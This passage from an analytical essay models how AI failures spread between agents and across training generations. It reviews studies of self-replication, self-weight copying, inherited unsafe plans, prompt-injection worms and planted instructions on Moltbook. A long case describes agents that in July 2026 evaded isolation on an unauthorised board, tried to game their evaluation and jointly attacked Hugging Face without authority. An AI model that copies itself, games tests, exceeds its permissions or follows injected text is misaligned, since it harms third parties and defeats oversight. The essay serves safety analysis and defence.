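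Another objection is that no model in these studies began replicating of its own accord. The nearest case is a trial by Pan and colleagues in which a system read that an upgrade would permanently shut it down and copied itself to another machine. Nobody had told it to replicate, but it had instructions to keep the system running during the upgrade, and copying was one way to obey. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests, copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

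Whether a model would start copying itself unprompted mainly affects how often seeds appear. A person can supply the first instruction, and the experts Live Science interviewed for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI running wild. In Palisade's four-machine chain, each copy passed the original prompt to the next. Once an outbreak has started, a model's reluctance lowers R only if the copies refuse to continue. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs in Palisade's first round, none in the second and 78% in the third. Rewording the task could get round the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can remove safety training by fine-tuning, so refusals do little to slow a deliberate attacker.

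## Judging failures that pass between agents

An AI failure can also spread without copying any program or weights. When an agent reads a false claim, a harmful instruction or a half-finished unsafe plan, its weights don't change, but the text enters its context and may shape what it does and writes next. Sending text takes almost no time and needs no GPU, so this kind of spread has different limits from spread by copying weights.

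R is still fan-out times adoption probability, and fan-out depends on how many agents an affected one contacts and for how long. For text, it helps to split adoption in two as well, into the probability that the text still contains the failure when it arrives and the probability that the recipient then adopts it. Suppose an agent with a false sales figure in its notes sends work to five new agents a day for two days. Half of what it sends still includes the figure, and agents that see the figure rely on it 30% of the time. R is then 5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

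Most studies measure only one or two of these four quantities, so their results have to be pieced together.

### Inheriting an unsafe plan

Wu and colleagues measured whether models adopt another agent's unsafe plan, using 20 workplace scenarios, such as releasing software or issuing refunds, that each included a prohibited action. They gave every model three kinds of input: a legitimate task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and the unfinished work of another agent that was about to carry out that action, with only the instruction "Continue". They generated the unsafe plans with a Qwen model whose refusals had been weakened. They counted harm only if the tested agent carried out the action itself.

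| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Models that rarely or never did harm on normal tasks often finished harmful work that another agent had started. A model's refusal of a direct request also poorly predicts what it will do with inherited work. The researchers ran each scenario only once per condition, so Qwen's five-point difference means little. A model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true harm rate of up to about 14%.

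If harm measured adoption exactly, a failure among agents like glm-5.3-flash-ioa would need a fan-out above 2.5 to grow, while a failure among agents like Qwen would need a fan-out only slightly above 1. But an agent that carries out a plan may not pass it on, and nobody checked whether a recipient would hand the plan to a third agent. Wu and colleagues write that their results "do not establish natural rare-event rates or demonstrate an autonomous cascade".

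Some of the plans were also cut short. When glm-5.3-flash-ioa received a plan that broke off in the middle of a thought or sentence, it did no harm in any of 38 trials. When the shortened plan ended with a complete command, it did harm in 6 of 22. DeepSeek did no harm in any of 60 trials with shortened plans, but it never completed the task safely either. It ran out of time or left the matter unresolved, which a tester who counted only harm would have mistaken for resistance.

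### Contacts that nobody planned

Operators often do not know which agents can reach each other. After OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, two test runs in separate containers could exchange text over a shared default network. The researchers gave one run the other's address, so the test shows that a path existed but not that an agent would find it. Switching off the receiver's network closed the path.

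People can also carry text between agents that have no connection to each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant that had a private memory. The assistants never exchanged messages, but their users gave them each other's reports and notes to read. The researchers planted one contaminated file in each group and tracked its message.

| Model | Adopts the message after reading it | Chance that a chain continues for another hop | Share of assistants affected |
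|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 84% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 93% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The chance that a chain continues differs from R because it counts a hop that reaches ten assistants the same as a hop that reaches one. The figures also overstate how well the message spreads on its own, because in these tests an outside server restored its original wording in each new file. The attack therefore depended on assistants that could send files to unknown servers. If an operator blocks that traffic, the assistants must reproduce the message from memory, which they do less faithfully.

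Lack of contact with the message limited its spread more than failure to adopt it did. The files that unaffected assistants opened contained the message only 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Affected assistants often left the message out of what they wrote.

The researchers estimated R directly in larger groups of 30 assistants with three contaminated files. Each assistant affected early on went on to affect 1.3 to 2.1 others. R fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out, but by then the message had reached 60% to 100% of the group. Cases rose by about one assistant every two time steps, with no visible doubling, so a steady rise in cases does not show that R is at or below 1.

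The spread was also very uneven. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the message to nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. A tester who followed three affected assistants chosen at random would see no onward spread about 15% of the time. In one run, a single file accounted for 22 of 30 cases, and the last of its readers took up the message 41 steps after an assistant wrote it. A widely read file is a hub, like a well-connected agent, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends screening such files first.

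### What survives retelling

Two demonstrations from 2024 showed that text and images could spread between agents. Morris II was a message that replicated itself among simplified email assistants. In Agent Smith, an image placed in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as the agents interacted in pairs. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that when a system stores incoming text and images unchanged, the software does the copying and no agent has to be persuaded. Spreading a message is harder when agents have to retell it, because each one can shorten it, soften it or leave out the request to pass it on.

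Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured this loss on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. Across 2,250 trials with five models, their attack completed its full cycle 63% of the time, ranging from 40% with the most resistant model to 84% with the least resistant. In a separate test, they followed 90 chains for up to five hops. When agents passed on a link or a software package, the content stayed the same, and the chains averaged 4.1 hops for links and 4.8 for packages. When each agent had to rewrite the message, the chains averaged 3.0 hops. In those chains, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague, and the instructions became vaguer.

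Zhang and colleagues expect failures to spread more slowly in the real world, and to succeed less often at each hop, because other messages also take up an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests.

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideas through chains of up to ten hops. They wiped the agents' contexts after each conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. Some ideas stayed mostly intact, but others changed a lot. For example, an appeal for AI rights became a general custom of treating other minds as real, and a claim about American dominance became a note about dependence on Linux. The share of agents that adopted the message and passed it on did not fall in chains where the meaning faded. R can therefore stay above 1 for the message while dropping below 1 for the original harm.

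When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that OpenClaw agents could run, an attack's harmful commands never ran, but 70% of the agents still passed its message on. An operator who looked only for damage would conclude that the restriction had ended the outbreak. If someone later relaxed the restriction, damage could begin at the same time wherever the message had spread.

### Honest errors and false consensus

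An honest mistake can spread without any instruction to pass it on, because agents share results as part of their work. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that agents can conform to a peer that is wrong, or keep an unsupported premise through later rounds of discussion. The AI Village agents that spent four days looking for a mailing list did something similar. Once several agents repeat a claim, their agreement looks like confirmation even if every answer traces back to the same message.

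More links between agents help them catch mistakes, but also give mistakes more ways to spread. Niu and colleagues asked when a network can both catch mistakes and limit their spread. They consider 32 agents, each right 65% of the time on its own. An agent that takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

They then follow one false claim through the same network. In their example, an agent that holds the claim exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times, on average, before someone or something corrects the agent. If q is the chance that an exposed neighbour adopts the claim and repeats it, then

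R = q × 0.12 × number of neighbours

With 16 neighbours, R is 1.92q, so it stays below 1 only if q is below about 0.52. If q is one third, any number of neighbours from 16 to 24 gives both 90% accuracy and an R below 1. If q is two thirds, R is already 1.28 at 16 neighbours, and no network in the model meets both requirements, so the operator has to make agents more sceptical or correct them sooner.

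This assumes that each added link adds exposure. If an agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, adding neighbours weakens each link and R stays the same. For example, R is the same whether ten neighbours each read a tenth of an agent's messages or one neighbour reads them all.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of voting, because it assumes that agents make independent mistakes, whereas different models often give the same wrong answer. The 16 neighbours may therefore be much worse at catching an error than 16 independent agents would be, but the error can still spread through any of them.

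Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of grok-4.3. They gave one copy a false answer and let it report to two, four or five others. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them adopted it, respectively, which is one third of those exposed each time. This confirms that more contacts produce more cases, but the experiment's design set the adoption rate. The researchers showed each agent how reliable its own source and its peer's report were, and in all 420 decisions the model followed the more reliable one or said it was unsure when they were equal. The average of 1.67 was above 1, but the error could not keep spreading in a group of six where only two agents had a source less reliable than the peer's report.

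### Errors that every agent leaves to another

How quickly an error is corrected depends partly on whether any agent considers it its job to correct it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

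With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

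Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models on the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The estimated difference shrank to 4 points among runs that were alike in whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same analysis explained much less of the gap on the news task, where it consistently accounted for the gap in only one model.

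A team can fail through diffusion of responsibility without any agent passing on an error, so this kind of failure is not itself a form of spread. Diffusion of responsibility still affects R, because errors that no agent corrects have more time to spread. The study did not measure how much more time, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Group chat helped only some models, and having agents review each other's work did little, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This is a little surprising, because Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams coped better with faulty agents when an inspector reviewed messages. Authority may explain the difference, since a reviewer could only ask for changes to one piece of work, whereas the most effective single remedy was a *safety lead*, an agent responsible for the whole program that could edit any file.

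Teams did best with both a safety lead and a written statement of the safety requirements, which the manager shared with every programmer. With both, they did about as well as a single agent on the sepsis task, and nearly as well on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. The document on its own hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm. It seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

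### Hidden instructions on Moltbook

The best-known field evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Riegler and Gautam analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the 72 hours up to January 31, 2026. They found that 506 posts, or 2.6%, contained instructions aimed at agents reading them, such as requests to upvote a post or follow an account.

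This shows that the instructions were present but not that they spread. The report describes manipulation between AI systems as effective, but Riegler and Gautam did not test whether readers obeyed the instructions or passed them on. At least some of the repetition came from one account, thehackerman, which wrote 60 of the 506 posts, 59 of them duplicates. *When Agents Talk* (2026) links this account and another called Hackerclaw to two apparent spam campaigns on January 31, with 7,179 posts between them, and discusses them as examples of people posting through programs. One person can post the same instruction a thousand times without any agent passing it on. To show spread, researchers would need to find agents that read the instruction and then posted it themselves.

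In a field test by the security company Zenity Labs, researchers published Moltbook posts with links to their own site, and more than 1,000 different agents visited it within a week, according to The Decoder. Many agents will therefore act on what they read on Moltbook. But visiting a link is a small request, and nobody knows how many agents saw the posts and ignored them. The test also did not ask agents to pass anything on, so it did not measure whether a failure would spread from one agent to another.

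Agents on Moltbook also interacted less than the number of posts suggests. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,485 posts over nine days and found that only 4.1% of interaction was reciprocal and 88.8% of comments were shallow. Failures could still spread, because a post can affect many readers who never reply, and attack posts drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones.

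The most direct evidence comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who searched real Moltbook activity and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no sign that any had been very successful. They also built a local copy of the site, where the method that had produced successful messages for one-to-one conversations failed. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the message, and an agent that did adopt it wrote a weaker version that affected no other agents. The researchers obtained moderate spread only with a hybrid in which a conventional program did part of the copying.

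### When these failures burn out

Short sessions stop a failure unless agents save it, and then how often they pass it on depends partly on where they saved it. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had saved a message in the standing instructions they load at the start of every session passed it on 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file passed it on 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it in the next session. Agents with other work also passed it on less, since those given a coding task often forgot to do so.

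A restart does not help if the agent reloads the failure. In the AgentWorm tests, the message was still in the standing instructions after five restarts in all 90 trials. OpenClaw has a setting that prevents this by running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a temporary environment whose changes disappear at the end of the session. With the sandbox on, none of 180 attacks succeeded. But none of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had it turned on. Most of the files they collected were templates or backups, so this is better evidence about what people copy when setting up an agent than about how large companies run theirs.

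Fully resetting every agent may not end a failure if a contaminated file is still being shared, because the next agent to open it starts the failure again. Operators therefore have to clean shared files as well as the agents' memories, or the reset will only reduce the number of cases temporarily.

Mixing models can also bring R below 1 if some of them resist the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, and it sometimes warned the other agent. If half the agents that received the false sales figure ran a model that never accepted it, R would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. However, messages developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, so using several developers' models does not guarantee that R will fall below 1. The groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* each ran a single model,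 which may have made spread easier than it would be in an office that uses several.

The evidence that checking by recipients limits spread is encouraging but inconsistent. In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents persuaded affected ones to delete the message. In the AgentWorm tests, the strongest of three sets of written warnings only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, partly because the attack's text ended up in the same file as the warning and the agent gave both equal weight. If a warning reduced adoption by that proportion in the 30-assistant groups, a failure with an R of 1.3 would fall to about 0.7 and die out, but one with an R of 2.1 would fall only to about 1.2 and keep spreading.

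Checks outside the agent's own reasoning avoid that conflict. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a filter that examines each new memory for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. It caught every contaminated memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent inheriting a plan check every consequential action against its current task and permissions before continuing, since another agent's plan to do something does not authorise it. They have not yet tested how much this would lower adoption.

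## A worked case: the OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that runs the public library of models. This is the best-documented case so far of a failure passing between agents outside an experiment. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, and investigators read about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Even so, nobody can calculate R from what has been published.

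Hugging Face published a reconstruction of the attack in late July. On August 26 OpenAI released a technical report, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, released an independent investigation with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### From one request to 1,200 agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a named flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the named flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed.

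Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. They could all install software from Artifactory, an internal package store that did not keep its users separate. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and noticed traces of other agents in the store. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, it left a request for ideas where the others could read it. By Greenblatt's count, 53 agents had posted within three hours and 76 within six.

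About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task but a much larger computing budget found the board. The first agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer began assigning work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

By then the agents could calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit it, because they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this. The false belief kept many agents working for days after they had the right answer, and gave them a reason to stay on the board. They turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

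On July 10 an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

### Seeds, route and contacts

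Using the board and attacking Hugging Face are different failures and should be counted separately. A request for ideas on July 8 started the main board. Agents in the same test had begun exchanging messages elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours earlier, but the agent that made the request did not know this.

Agents had used earlier boards too. OpenAI traces the first message, an agent's request to others for a missing file, to a training run on May 12. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on June 27 led responders to an improvised board, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On July 6 OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory after an outage, which erased all the messages. Two days later agents were communicating through it again.

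The most likely reason is that the tendency was in the weights. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI found that in rare cases this model had learned during training to use improvised channels, and that training had reinforced the habit. Erasing the messages did not change the weights. To this extent the boards were a common-cause failure, in which many copies of one model responded the same way to the same obstacle.

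Unlike agents that email each other, these agents communicated through a shared store, where any agent that looked could read a message, even after its author's run had ended. An agent's fan-out therefore depended on how many others read its messages, including those that read them after it had stopped running.

The seed of the attack was the discovery on July 11, and the route was the board. The evidence of spread is much stronger here, because hundreds of agents are very unlikely to have found the same unknown flaw independently on the same morning, and the transcripts show agents reading about it and changing their plans.

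### What the 90% measures

Greenblatt reports that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined the attack. This is the closest figure in the case to an adoption probability, but it applies to a select group. All 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so they were already cooperating with other agents on ways to cheat. About 58% of all the agents that ever used the board took part in the attack, but many of the rest may have finished before it started.

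The 90% figure also reflects repeated exposure, since an agent on the board could read dozens of messages about Hugging Face in a morning. If each message had a 20% chance of persuading an agent, ten messages would persuade 89% of agents. Multiplying the 90% by the number of messages an agent sent would therefore greatly overestimate R.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents left the board and refused to take part, but this did little to slow the rest. Alerting a human might have slowed them, but Greenblatt searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and none that tried.

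Adoption also rose after news that the attack worked. Before anyone had shown this, about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved. A test on July 10 would have given a far lower adoption probability than a test of the same model on the same board a day later.

### Why the joining curve does not give R

The number of agents that had posted grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour on average. At that pace, about 2,800 agents would have posted after six hours, but only 76 had. Only 23 new agents posted in the second three hours, compared with 52 in the first, although far more agents were already on the board.

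If participants were recruiting others and plenty of unaffected agents remained within reach, the number of newcomers should have risen with the number of participants. One explanation for the slowdown is that few of the agents looking around Artifactory that night were left to join. Another is that agents found the board through their own searches, so the number already posting made little difference.

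The joining curve rose again when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. Suppose 20 agents an hour find a board and half of them post. The board gains ten participants an hour, whether it already has 50 or 500. If the company launches five times as many agents, the board gains 50 an hour. An analyst who saw only the joining curve would infer fivefold growth, even if no participant had recruited anyone.

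Agents could also arrive at the same behaviour without copying it. On July 9 an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which no other agent used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. The earliest clear case of copying that Greenblatt found came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected an existing mailbox and made its own. On a chart of mailboxes over time, all three would look like one idea spreading.

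If nearly all the agents that joined the attack were responding to the same few posts, the outbreak was one very large generation instead of a chain. An agent that persuades 480 others has an enormous fan-out, but that doesn't tell us whether any of the 480 would have persuaded anyone else. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 25 had a direct assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour, and 97 were trying to get information about the scoring. Many of them may have needed to learn only that the attack was possible in order to join.

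Estimating R requires knowing which message brought in each new participant and who wrote it. The investigators matched many messages with their writers and readers, so some of this data exists. They used it to trace projects and did not publish how many participants each agent brought in.

### Why activity fell

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. They came from two batches that had started at different times. Greenblatt thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, because agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, but the cause is unknown. All eleven of the agents that investigators classed as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day.

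Records from Hugging Face, the victim, show the same decline. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals. The hourly rates below account for partial first and last days, since the records start at 02:28 on July 9 and end at 14:14 on July 13.

| Day | Recovered actions | Actions per hour |
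|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | 176 |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 47 |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 320 |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 162 |
| July 13 | 1,130 | 79 |

These are counts of actions, and the number of agents can change independently. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face attributing the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent". A defender who sees hundreds of agents as a single intruder cannot count cases.

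The rate halved after the mass stop, but the remaining agents kept going without their coordinators. OpenAI dates the download of Hugging Face's private source code to 00:50 on July 13, about 23 hours after the stop.

The attack was also failing at its purpose, because it had produced nothing that would help the agents deceive the scoring program. The coordinator from July 9 had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, but it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no link. On July 13 Hugging Face shut the agents out. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, while others went back to attacking Artifactory and obtained administrator access to it that day.

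### Longer runs and new agents

If the runs had lasted longer, more agents would have been on the board at once. If ten agents an hour join and each stays for two days, the board levels off at 480 active agents. With four-day runs, it levels off at 960. It stays at that level as long as new agents keep joining at that rate, even if participants recruit nobody.

More agents would probably also have joined if the runs had been longer. OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to take part, since they had more time to give up on the intended solution and explore. But agents that learned how the scoring worked could have submitted their flags and finished within hours, so a correct post about the scoring program might have led agents to leave the board faster than any security measure would have.

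Later events give some direct evidence of what a supply of new agents would have done. After July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not need to be running for this to happen. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, after another security alert, and on July 20 it disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that agents had used for messages.

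OpenAI decided how many agents to launch, and the board could spread only among those, so launching more would not by itself have made growth exponential. That limit would have disappeared if participants had been able to start more agents themselves or had reached agents at other companies.

### Limits of the investigation

The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later. That period ends when the board was going quiet and leaves out the following week, which would show whether the failure was dying out. OpenAI describes some events from that week but does not report how many agents were still using the board.

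OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so they cover agents that came into contact with it. Readers can't tell from them how many other agents had a chance to find the board and did not. OpenAI also withheld the number of agents it launched and the size of their budgets. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so the 1,200 participants were at most 6% of the total, but most of the others may never have seen the board. Without the launch figures, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of new batches from that of recruitment.

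The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a check against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be off by hours. The broad rise and fall is therefore reliable, but the estimates may give the wrong order for two agents' first contacts with the board.

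AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and Greenblatt could not rule out that it had misreported some findings. It certainly made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data in an early chart. The first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, but the final set covered a little over 90% of activity on the board.

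### Did it burn out?

One reading is that the outbreak died out on its own because the agents had tried an idea, gained nothing from it, and were losing interest. The board was much quieter by the end of July 13, and at least one leading coordinator had apparently lost interest in the attack before its own run ended.

I think the evidence better fits a failure that faded because the agents involved were temporary. The largest loss of agents hit two batches at the same moment and probably had an outside cause. The surviving agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out, and some then chose another target. Later agents started using the board again, which would have been less likely if the failure had exhausted whatever made it attractive.

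This reading does not require an R above 1, because if a fixed share of new agents find the board for themselves, it will last as long as the company keeps launching agents and leaves the board in place. The attack on Hugging Face probably did spread from agent to agent, at least for a few hours on July 11, but by then over 90% of the agents within reach had joined, so we can't tell how far it would have gone in a larger group.

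## Judging failures that pass through training data

OpenAI traced the message boards of July 2026 partly to a habit that its research model had picked up in training. Models write web pages, code and practice examples for other models, and a successor trained on this text may pick up the same habit. If the next model then learns it from the successor's text, restarting agents and wiping their notes will not stop the habit from being passed on.

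One pass round this loop usually takes months, because a developer has to release a model, let its text spread, collect that text and train again. Fine-tuning one model directly on another's answers can shorten this to days. The failure grows only if a model trained on an affected model's output shows it more strongly than the affected model did. Most studies cover a single pass, from a teacher with the failure to a student. A failure can pass from teacher to student every time and still fade, if each student shows it less than its teacher did.

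### Model collapse

Researchers have studied general loss of quality longer than any other fault of this kind. Shumailov and colleagues named it *model collapse* in 2023 and published their work in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), they trained each model only on data from the model before it, and the rarest parts of the original data disappeared over several rounds. In their account, as *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it, models first lose the rare cases, and later their output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

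Random sampling is enough to cause the first stage. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and each generation trains on 10,000 documents. Even if a model reproduces every frequency perfectly, its next 10,000 documents have a 37% chance of not mentioning the disease. A model trained only on those documents cannot learn about the disease, and neither can any model after it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that this setup discards the old data at every step, whereas developers tend to add to what they have. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. To compare the two practices, they trained series of small language models on stories for young children. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each new model trained either on the previous model's stories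 alone or on those stories plus all the earlier ones.

When new stories replaced the old, the models' error on test stories rose over the generations. By the eighth, one model was writing "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The contrast was less clear for models that generate images of faces. Their error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

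### Why keeping old data limits the error

A simple regression shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a true rule, w, turns inputs into outputs, and every measured output includes some random noise. The first generation estimates the rule from T real data points. Because of the noise its estimate is slightly off, at w + e₁, where e₁ is a random error. Call the average squared size of that error V. With d inputs and noise of variance σ²,

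V = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The second generation receives T new points, which the first generation's rule produced with fresh noise. If these replace the real data, the second estimate centres on w + e₁ instead of w, and adds an error of its own. After n generations the estimate is

w + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent, so their average squares add up to nV, which has no upper limit.

If the data accumulate, generation n trains on n batches of equal size. When every batch uses the same inputs, the estimate from all of them is the average of the estimates from each. The first n − 1 batches average to the previous generation's rule, and the new batch gives that same rule plus eₙ. The new error therefore enters with a weight of only 1/n, and the estimate is

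w + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

The nth model's average squared error is V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), where V is the error of a model trained only on real data. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the hundredth model's error is at most 65% higher than V.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a developer that discards the old data but generates a larger set each time, so that generation n trains on n batches from the latest model. The error then grows slowly but without limit, so having more data does not explain the earlier result.

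| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger sets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

*(Average squared error, as a multiple of V)*

An error from the third generation is still the same size in the tenth, so the loop gain is exactly 1 in all three columns. The total rises because each generation adds a new error. Collapse under replacement is therefore much slower than the rise in the fly book's price, which grew by 27% with each pass. The same equations show that accumulation never removes any error, even the first, because no new real data arrive.

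### Which case resembles real training?

Later work seems to contradict the reassuring result partly because papers define "collapse" differently. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. It defines collapse as the gap between a model trained on a mixture and one trained on the same amount of real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only for an error that keeps growing without limit. Synthetic data can cause a lasting error that doesn't grow, so both findings can be true. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that a synthetic share of 0.1% can be enough to stop a model improving as it gets more data. That would be a serious problem for a developer, but it arises in a single step. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still uses "collapse" for both kinds of result.

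Papers disagree about how far the bounded result extends. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) calls accumulation the more realistic workflow and notes that it works even when nobody separates real data from synthetic. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share falls towards zero, provided the number of samples grows very slowly with the number of generations. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though all the old data remain. These cases are artificial, but the exact conditions that separate the two outcomes are still unknown.

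The accumulation model is harsher than the present web in that it adds no human text after the first generation, so synthetic data make up half of the second training set and 90% of the tenth. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than 5 million web pages and found that the share containing AI text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. AI text was much less common on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites. It was least common on the pages most central to the web's network of links, so a developer that favours well-linked pages will collect less of it.

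*DeGenTWeb* (2026) counts whole sites dominated by machine-written text. In one sample, their share grew from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% by early 2025. The two figures of 25% measure different things, and neither measures what models train on, because developers filter web text heavily and deliberately add synthetic text. Real training looks closer to accumulation than to replacement, because old text stays available and people keep writing. The exception is a small developer that repeatedly fine-tunes its model only on that model's latest answers.

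### Traits that travel in unrelated text

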